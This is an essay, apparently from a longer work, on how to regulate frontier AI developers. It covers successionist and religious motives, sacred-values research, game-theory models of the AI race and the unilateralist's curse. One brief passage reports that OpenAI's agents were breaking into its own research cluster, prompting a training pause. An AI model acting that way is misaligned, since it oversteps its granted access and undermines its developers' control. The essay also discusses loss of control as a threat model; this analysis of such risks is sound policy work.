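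The closest link between successionism and a frontier developer comes from a second-hand account. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a late-night argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the next stage of cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans first. Musk, who now competes with Google, has told the story too. Page has not run Google's parent company since 2019, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long controlled most of its shareholder votes. Even if the story is accurate, it shows what one powerful shareholder thought, not that Google DeepMind trains models to replace people.

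Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a looser movement that began online in 2022. Its leading advocate is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Early e/acc writings start from a hypothesis in physics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that use up energy faster. They claim that civilisation should follow this tendency by growing and becoming more intelligent, and they describe the movement as having no particular loyalty to biological life. Even if the hypothesis were right, it would not follow that people ought to further this tendency. Verdon founded a chip company, Extropic, which does not train frontier models.

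Many people who adopted the label meant only that they liked technology and disliked regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen made the strongest version of the moral case against slowing AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that AI will save lives, so people will die if it is slowed down, and he called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Someone who believes that has a reason to resist a limit even if they lose a lot by doing so. But the belief depends on a prediction about how many lives AI will save or endanger, and evidence about risk could change it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies but doesn't train frontier models itself.

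No developer near the frontier has publicly adopted worship of AI, human succession or e/acc as its purpose, though individual founders, employees or investors may privately hold any of these views. A regulator should plan for the possibility that a more devout developer will appear, but that possibility does not explain why today's developers are hard to regulate.

If such a developer appeared in the United States, its beliefs could give it a legal argument against a federal rule. Under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, a federal rule that substantially burdens religious practice must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Supreme Court extended this protection to closely held companies in 2014. Courts ask whether a belief is sincere but avoid ruling on whether it is true. Preventing mass deaths would almost certainly count as a compelling interest,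 so any dispute would probably be about whether a less restrictive rule could prevent them too.

### Whether AI culture is itself a religion

Some critics think the whole culture around AI has become religious, so looking for churches misses the point. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, finds close parallels to gods, prophets, damnation and eternal life. One of his main examples is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. In it, a future superintelligence wants to have existed as early as possible, so it punishes everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of the idea. Epstein compares the thought experiment to hell and to the pressure to convert unbelievers.

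He anticipates the reply that people who talk this way are joking or speaking loosely, and answers with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist. Cannon says that the resurrection of the dead and the technological "singularity" are the same thing. The singularity is a point at which machine intelligence outstrips human understanding. Cannon is clearly sincere, but he runs a company that sells health supplements. The Basilisk is also weak evidence of belief. Yudkowsky has said that he never thought the argument worked, and that he removed it because it could distress people.

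In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a related charge that is more directly about the leading developers. They group seven movements under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their ideas include improving human beings through technology and giving people in the far future heavy weight in decisions today. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they turned artificial general intelligence into a utopian goal. They recommend that engineers instead build systems that have a defined purpose and that others can test.

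People who took superhuman AI seriously long before most investors did helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic get started. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference on the singularity. A foundation associated with effective altruism gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

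James Hughes and Eli Sennesh (2023) compared the TESCREAL account to a conspiracy theory and objected that it leaves out the left-wing tradition within transhumanism. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), argued that it lumps together people who disagree about fundamental matters. Another reply is that a claim's resemblance to religion doesn't show whether it is true. Predictions of AI disaster could resemble the Book of Revelation and still be correct, and the way to check them is to look at what the systems do.

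The charge that AI developers have religious aims is of limited use to a regulator, mainly because critics make it against people who want opposite things. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* finds religious language among accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, and among "doomers", who expect it to cause a catastrophe. Many doomers would welcome strict limits. Religious talk about AI among a developer's staff therefore does not show whether they would obey a rule, fight it or ask for a tougher one.

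### What experiments on sacred values found

Psychologists call a value sacred if a person refuses to trade it for any material benefit, and they have studied what happens when someone offers such a trade.

*Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Participants read one of several hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. One version contained only that concession. A second added a material benefit, such as money or a life free of violence. In a third, the other side also made a painful symbolic concession on one of its own sacred values. The researchers measured reactions such as anger, disgust and support for violence.

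Just under half of the settlers believed that giving up the land was never permissible, whatever the benefit. Among participants who treated the issue in their experiment as sacred, the added benefit made opposition more violent, while the symbolic concession from the other side made it less violent. A standard economic model predicts that a better offer should never make a deal less acceptable, but these participants seem to have seen the money as a bribe. The added benefit did not backfire in the same way among participants who did not see the issue as sacred.

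Atran and two other colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews with political leaders, although interviews are much weaker evidence than an experiment. A senior Hamas official rejected one proposal more firmly after they added money to it, but said an Israeli apology would be important as a beginning.

These conflicts are old and concern holy or ancestral land. A later paper, *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (Dehghani et al., 2010), is closer to AI because it studied attitudes to a modern technology. It used experiments within a survey of Iranians and found that a small but politically significant minority treated nuclear energy as sacred. In that minority, offers of economic rewards and threats of economic punishment both increased anger and disapproval. The paper did not find this pattern for nuclear weapons. A government programme only a few decades old had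 apparently become sacred to some people, so AI could too.

None of these experiments involved a company or an AI developer. The participants reacted to hypothetical deals, and their anger in a survey doesn't show that they would break a law. An organisation also differs from a lone believer, because its board can replace a devout chief executive, and its investors and staff may not share his beliefs. Iran itself accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agreement allowed it to keep enriching uranium, which let its leaders say they had not given up a national right. That outcome fits the research fairly well, but it also shows that material pressure can work on a state even when some of its citizens consider the programme sacred.

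If a developer really treated AI as sacred, the experiments suggest that a regulator should not try to buy it off, and might do better to present tests as serving the developer's own aim. For example, a believer who wants a good successor to humanity has a reason to check that the successor is good. No one has tried this on an AI developer, and it would fail with someone who thought any delay was wrong. Chip controls would still work then because they don't require persuasion.

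### Religious arguments for restraint

Religious belief can also make people more willing to accept limits. Traditional believers disagree about AI. Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor, told Solon that AI could take part in "Christ's redemptive purposes" if its makers gave it Christian values. The Catholic Church has become one of the most prominent advocates of regulation. In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, warned that putting a human creation in the place of God is idolatry, a judgement that would apply to Way of the Future.

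Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) discusses "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" as part of Catholic social teaching, the church's tradition of writing on economic and political life. The pope signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution and defended workers' rights (Vatican, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). According to The Korea Times, the encyclical calls for robust regulation of AI and slower development.

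At the launch in May, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he reached this view after talking with people in the industry, some of whom warned him about autonomous weapons that humans could no longer effectively govern. In an August address to a group of Catholic legislators, he called human dignity and AI "one of the defining questions of our age" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026).

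The pope told a Vatican meeting of AI researchers that the ethical principles are already known, and that the "most urgent" task is to identify international institutions that can put them into practice. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy for harm, according to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*. He added that machines are tools, and that no one should give them legal status or let them make life-or-death decisions. He disagrees with successionists about the status of machines, and with Thiel, who has argued that the Antichrist would come to power by promising safety through global regulation.

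The church cannot fine a developer or inspect its servers, so its influence depends on persuading people who can. The USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) describes nearly a decade of private talks, the Minerva Dialogues, between church leaders and executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. These contacts may influence executives, but they also let companies associate themselves with the pope's moral authority while they continue to compete.

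A religious duty to hold back has one advantage over an agreement based on interests. Someone who thinks building a certain system is wrong will not start building it just because a rival has. If many engineers felt that way, a developer that ignored a limit might struggle to find staff. There is no evidence that the encyclical has had this effect.

### Mixed motives

Most developers have more than one of these aims, and their public statements are a poor guide to which matters most. In 2014 Musk said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He helped found OpenAI the following year and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. He may have changed his mind, decided that a dangerous technology was safer in his hands, or seen a business opportunity, and his actions fit all three explanations.

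OpenAI's early history shows the same mixture of motives. Its founders set it up as a non-profit to benefit humanity, but by 2017 they were discussing a for-profit company that could raise far more money. In an email that later emerged in a lawsuit, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that Musk's proposed terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. The dispute was about money, control and the fate of humanity, but a regulator who read only OpenAI's public mission statement would have learned only about the last.

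Religious language can also be useful in business. In a 2013 blog post, Altman wrote that the most successful founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion", and at some point find that a company is the easiest way to do it. A sense of mission helps a company recruit scarce researchers, and it may persuade investors to wait longer for a profit. But a profitable belief can still be sincere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, makes this point about Thiel, whose theology would protect his investments but who has studied the subject seriously for years.

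Mixed motives make some developers easier to regulate. A developer that wants both to transform the world and to make a profit can still lose customers, and it needs chips whatever it believes. Mixed motives also make it easier for a developer to justify breaking a rule, because its leaders can tell investors that an early release will make money, the government that it will keep the country ahead, and themselves that it will save lives.

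A developer's conduct is better evidence of its aims than its mission statement, especially when it has to give something up. Several developers say they would accept stricter limits if their rivals had to accept them too. A government can test this by proposing a law that applies to all of them and includes inspections. A developer that mainly wants profit or a secure position has good reason to accept, while one that wants to dominate, or that thinks delay is a sin, will try to avoid the law. The test isn't perfect, since a developer can have honest objections to a badly drafted law. But if it rejects every draft and never proposes one of its own, that is evidence that it doesn't want limits even when they bind its rivals.

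## Why a developer that slows down alone may change little

A developer that sincerely wants limits still has to consider what its rivals will do. Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that restraint by some developers does not reduce the danger, because the others proceed. Its defenders usually use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They tend to describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be a different game in which agreement is more likely.

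### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The earlier example of ten developers was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if nobody defects than if everyone does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit if not. Economists also call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if assured that the other will.

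A simple model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, can produce either game. Two developers each choose between building superhuman AI fast and holding back. If both hold back, nothing changes. If only one builds, it wins the race, and if both build, each has an equal chance of winning. The winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. But with probability *p*, the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both developers lose *D*.

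Suppose *W* is 10 and *D* is 90. At a 5% danger, a developer that builds alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The table lists developer A's payoff first, then developer B's.

| Choices | Danger of 5% | Danger of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A fast, B careful | 5, −14 | −10, −26 |
| A careful, B fast | −14, 5 | −26, −10 |
| Both fast | −4.5, −4.5 | −18, −18 |

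When *p* is 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both end up at −4.5 when they could have had zero by both being careful. When *p* is 20%, it is a stag hunt, because a developer whose rival is careful does better by being careful too. The game changes from the first kind to the second when *p* passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% here.

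Much of the disagreement about whether the race can stop is about that fraction. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building superhuman AI and using it are the same act, so the loser never gets to retaliate. In this model, a threshold of 50% or more means that winning is at least as good as losing control is bad. Some people may value winning that much. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who expects AI to cure ageing could see a fast win as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

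A stag hunt can still end badly if the players don't trust each other. If the danger is 20%, a developer should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will be. If the danger is 12%, it would need to be about 81% sure. Fear of losing also raises this threshold. If the penalty for losing were 30 instead of 10, the 44% would become 62%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a similar worry in 2024. He wrote that being months behind could mean being permanently behind, so any arms control agreement would be unstable.

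The two developers may also rate the danger differently, in which case the less worried one can set the pace for both. Suppose A puts the danger at 20% and B puts it at 5%. B will go fast whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but it expects B to go fast, so it goes fast too, because its payoff is then −18 instead of −26.

A penalty can change this even if no developer changes its views. At a 5% danger, a fine of 6 for racing would make racing alone worth −1, so a developer would hold back if it expected its rival to. With a fine of 10, it would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

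In this model, the chance of disaster is *p* whether one developer races or both do. A developer that holds back alone changes only who wins, so premise 3 is true by assumption. The more useful question is whether competition itself makes developers less careful.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

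A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The team stops lowering its safety level when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or stays at complete safety if that number is above 1. When every team chooses this level, none can do better by changing only its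 own, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

The paper also covers the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where all teams know each other's capabilities. With *μ* = 2, its formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
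| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

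A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is always safest, but knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and skill matters little. They also warn that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement. According to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 showing how much better its models had become at predicting text during pretraining, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the measure as a way to pace development. Such figures could help developers check a shared limit, but without a limit, each developer would learn from them how close its rivals are.

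The paper does not cover the case where only one team is careful, but its assumptions are enough to calculate the result. If five teams know nothing about capabilities, and *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, each chooses a safety level of 0.4.

| Teams that take full care | What the others do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay at 0.4 | 60% |
| One | Stay at 0.4 | 58% |
| One | Adjust to a weaker rival, to about 0.48 | 50% |
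| Four, required by law | The holdout stays at 0.4 | 30% |
| Four, required by law | The holdout adjusts, to about 0.7 | About 10% |

The careful team's chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%, so its care hardly ever matters directly. Most of the benefit comes from its rivals, which can take slightly more care once one competitor is unlikely to win. When four teams slow down, the result is much less favourable to premise 3. The remaining team wins more often, but it also has less reason to cut corners, because it can win without doing so.

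Unlike these teams, real developers cannot guarantee complete safety by taking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out people who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, and a holdout run by such people would behave differently. Their teams draw their capabilities from the same range, which is a poor description of the United States and China. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft, models two states whose technical knowledge can differ. The percentages above are therefore not forecasts, but they show that a rule can work far better than one developer's restraint, even with a holdout.

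### Whether AI meets the five conditions

Dasdan proves that when his five conditions hold, the only equilibrium is for every developer to race. He also shows that removing any one condition breaks the trap, so someone who wants to regulate AI can treat the conditions as targets. Whether each condition holds depends on which developers are involved.

| Condition | Among the five American developers | Between American and Chinese developers |
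|---|---|---|
| Several independent decision-makers | Yes, until a government binds them all | Yes |
| A two-way choice that harms others | Harm yes, two-way choice no | Harm yes, two-way choice no |
| Racing pays more whatever the others do | Only if the danger seems low enough | The same, with military fears added |
| Everyone would be better off if all held back | Probably | Probably, if both take the danger seriously |
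| Severe barriers to enforcement | No | Yes, though their size is disputed |

He says in his own proof that a central authority with binding power over every player, such as Congress for the American developers, removes the first condition. One of his examples, from the economist Thomas Schelling, works the same way. Hockey players went without helmets because each wanted a slight edge, although all would have been safer with them, and they had no binding league rule requiring helmets.

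The second condition is too simple, because a developer's delay can vary in length, from two weeks to two years, for example. Dasdan replies that a little more speed always brings a little more advantage, so every developer ends up going at full speed. That follows only if the added danger never outweighs the added advantage. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams often settle somewhere between no safety and complete safety.

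His third and fourth conditions are hard to defend together in the way he tries to. He argues that even the likely winner would be better off if everyone held back, because a rushed system is so dangerous that winning has negative expected value. But then a developer whose rivals all hold back would do better to hold back too, so racing is no longer the better choice "regardless". The payoffs look like those in the 20% column of the earlier table. He could make a weaker claim, that winning is worth having but a race is still bad for everyone, as in the 5% column. This is consistent, but it holds only if the danger is neither trivial nor very large.

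Bank runs, another of his examples, have the same problem. He says depositors gain by withdrawing *if others might withdraw*. A depositor who is sure the others will stay has no reason to withdraw, so a run is closer to a stag hunt. Deposit insurance ended most runs by giving depositors that assurance.

He has good evidence that competition puts pressure on developers. OpenAI began as a non-profit, created a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to raise money for compute, and became a public benefit corporation in 2025, which removed limits on its fundraising. He also admits that his argument weakens if developers ignore the risk of catastrophe. His index of coordination difficulty then falls from about 3,981 to about 1,000, roughly level with climate change. Such exact scores for something nobody can measure deserve little weight, but the admission is useful because it makes developers' beliefs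 part of the problem.

### Katja Grace's objection

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued since at least 2022 that fast development may be a mistake even for a selfish developer. She wrote in *Time* in 2023 that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because he expects to be more careful than Bob, who might go first, but if the ice breaks, they all fall in.

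In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what developers do from what would benefit them. Developers are clearly racing. Several cities might also race to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, but whether they should depends on what is inside the horses. She thinks this distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination before trying it.

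*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) also disputes that valuable technologies always go ahead. Grace's examples include human cloning and the genetic modification of embryos, which many countries barely pursue even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back. US regulators also banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. None of these technologies is as profitable as AI, and it is easy to blame the maker of a medical product that harms its users. But the examples show that competition doesn't always push a technology forward. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure above zero as unlimited and any rule that misses one dangerous project as worthless, a view close to premise 3.

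Her objection is strongest for disasters that would also destroy the developer. In her 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both given figures of 10% or more. People who believe that, and who fear extinction much more than they value winning, are in a stag hunt.

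The objection is weaker for smaller harms, such as a wave of cyberattacks, because the developer keeps the revenue while others suffer most of the damage. For these harms the race is still close to a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer may need to face a penalty before it will slow down. Grace partly accepts this, noting that researchers and investors may care a lot whether Meta beats Microsoft, even though it hardly matters to most people.

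### What developers held back in 2026

Developers slowed down voluntarily in 2026, but Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason for such a condition. In its model, when all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead, so a developer with a rival just behind it takes very little care.

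Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 for premise 3, because withholding Mythos did not stop a competitor from building a comparable model.

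OpenAI slowed down mostly because of problems with its own systems. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A developer whose agents are breaking into its own research cluster has good reason to stop, whatever its rivals are doing. By 26 November, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

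On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions). No particular incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

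A six-week delay matters for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away, because it would use up half of a three-month lead. It matters more now that Anthropic is moving faster than before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, the company would make as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve.

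But in September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14-day waiting period. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic, and even then the six waiting periods would add just 84 days.

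Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. It still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in an October filing before its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution.

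Google did not appear to slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a coding index, according to Google. All four came out before Amodei's essay, so they cannot have been a reaction to it. They show that Google kept releasing models while Anthropic waited, but not that it sped up because of the wait.

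### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks one careful company can change how its competitors behave by showing that a responsible practice is possible, then letting competition for staff and customers spread it. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

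In the earlier payoff table, this would work like the fine on speed. If a careful rival took staff and customers worth 6 from a fast developer, the fast developer would prefer to be careful too when the danger is 5%. So the race to the top can work in principle if the rewards for visible care are large compared with the gains from speed.

So far the method seems to work best for practices that require little sacrifice. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI made the same promise. But Mowshowitz writes that both companies have since given evaluators less than full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A long delay is a far greater sacrifice than admitting a few evaluators, and Amodei's recruitment story gives little reason to think competitors would copy one. Amodei also offers no figures that outsiders could use to check how often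 the method works.

Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real, but worries that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. His main objection is that Anthropic builds more capable AI partly so that others will follow its example on safety, but they follow it on capability as well. Amodei concedes that leading the industry gives a company more influence over safety and also accelerates the field. He adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence others by setting an example, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to advance the frontier, especially since he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate".

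Which of them is right depends on whether the safety practices that spread because of Anthropic outweigh the speed it added to the race, and nobody has compared the two. The comparison would matter less if a law required the same practices of every developer, because no company would need to stay ahead to set an example. Amodei wants such a law too, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

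## When one developer is enough to cause the harm

A law that bound all the leading American companies would ease the race among them, but some harms can happen without a race. If ten developers each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and nine keep the weights private, the tenth can still publish its own. Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is most plausible in cases like this, because the other nine developers' caution doesn't undo the release.

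### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that one member of a group can cause harm even when everyone means well. The paper describes a group in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone, and each does so only if they think it would serve the common good. Some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them, but the most optimistic member decides what happens. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

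If *n* developers decide independently and each has a chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this chance is about 5% for five developers and about 63% for a hundred. Ten developers that each made one such decision a year would also reach 63% after ten years, because they would have made a hundred decisions.

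*p* could be much higher than 1%. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each member's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. Suppose the step has a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A member goes ahead whenever its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

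Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, note that selfish members of a group can go wrong by misjudging what they will gain, or by judging it correctly and taking it at everyone else's expense. Most frontier developers want money or power as well as the common good, so they could go wrong in either way.

### Linked judgements and joint action

Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research, use similar safety tests and hire one another's staff. Suppose that nine times out of ten, every developer sees the danger and holds back. The tenth time, they all rely on the same flawed test, and each has a 10% chance of going ahead. Each developer's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is lower than if they decided independently. The chance of harm also changes if at least two developers must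 go ahead to cause it.

| Developers able to act | One is enough, independent | One is enough, shared test | Two needed, independent | Two needed, shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 26% | 10% |

When one developer can cause the harm alone, the danger is lower if developers' judgements are correlated, because their mistakes then tend to fall on the same few occasions. The opposite is true in a small group when the harm takes two developers, because two are most likely to go wrong at once by making a shared mistake.

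Requiring several parties to agree is much safer still. If a training run needed the consent of a developer, a cloud company and a government, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. But any of them could also block something good. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If ten signatories are each independently 95% likely to ratify, the treaty has only a 60% chance of taking effect.

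The formula also treats all developers as equally likely to go ahead. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 40%, and a regulator that stopped seven of them would cut it to 14%. Suppose instead that one developer is determined to publish and has a 90% chance of doing so, while the other nine have a 5% chance each. The total is then 94%, and stopping the nine reduces it only to 90%. So regulating some developers is nearly useless only if one of the others is almost certain to go ahead.

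### How a group can lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for members to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail if members don't know who else could act, if the evidence is dangerous to share, or if they still disagree after discussion.

A member can also correct for the curse on its own by estimating, before it acts, what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has considered it and declined. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar adjustment because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a member of a pair should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if its estimate is more than 1. The calculation is too demanding for most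 real decisions, but a developer could still treat its rivals' refusal to publish a similar model as evidence that it has missed something.

The third remedy is for each member to leave the decision to the group, by following existing law or holding a vote, even if they still think the group is wrong. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for continuing the work.

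A vote among frontier developers would exclude anyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build, so the electorate would lean towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms, and also ask whether a nation that intends to ignore the result should get a vote. National law avoids the first problem because it can give a say to people who don't build frontier AI. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that national law creates a new version of the unilateralist's curse between nations, since the most optimistic government will allow what the others forbid.

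National laws would still help by reducing the number of separate decisions. If the American and Chinese governments each decided for all their developers, and each had the same 16% chance of error as a single developer in the example, the chance of at least one wrong decision would fall from 82% to 29%.

Some critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse needs correcting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that the paper by Bostrom and colleagues concedes that history gives its principle little support. Dissenters who acted alone brought about much of what people now call progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past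 societies were perhaps so deferential that a little rashness did them good. The historical record also contains only mistakes that civilisation survived, so although it is a reasonable guide to leaks and scientific heresies, it is a poor guide to an irreversible step that could kill millions of people.

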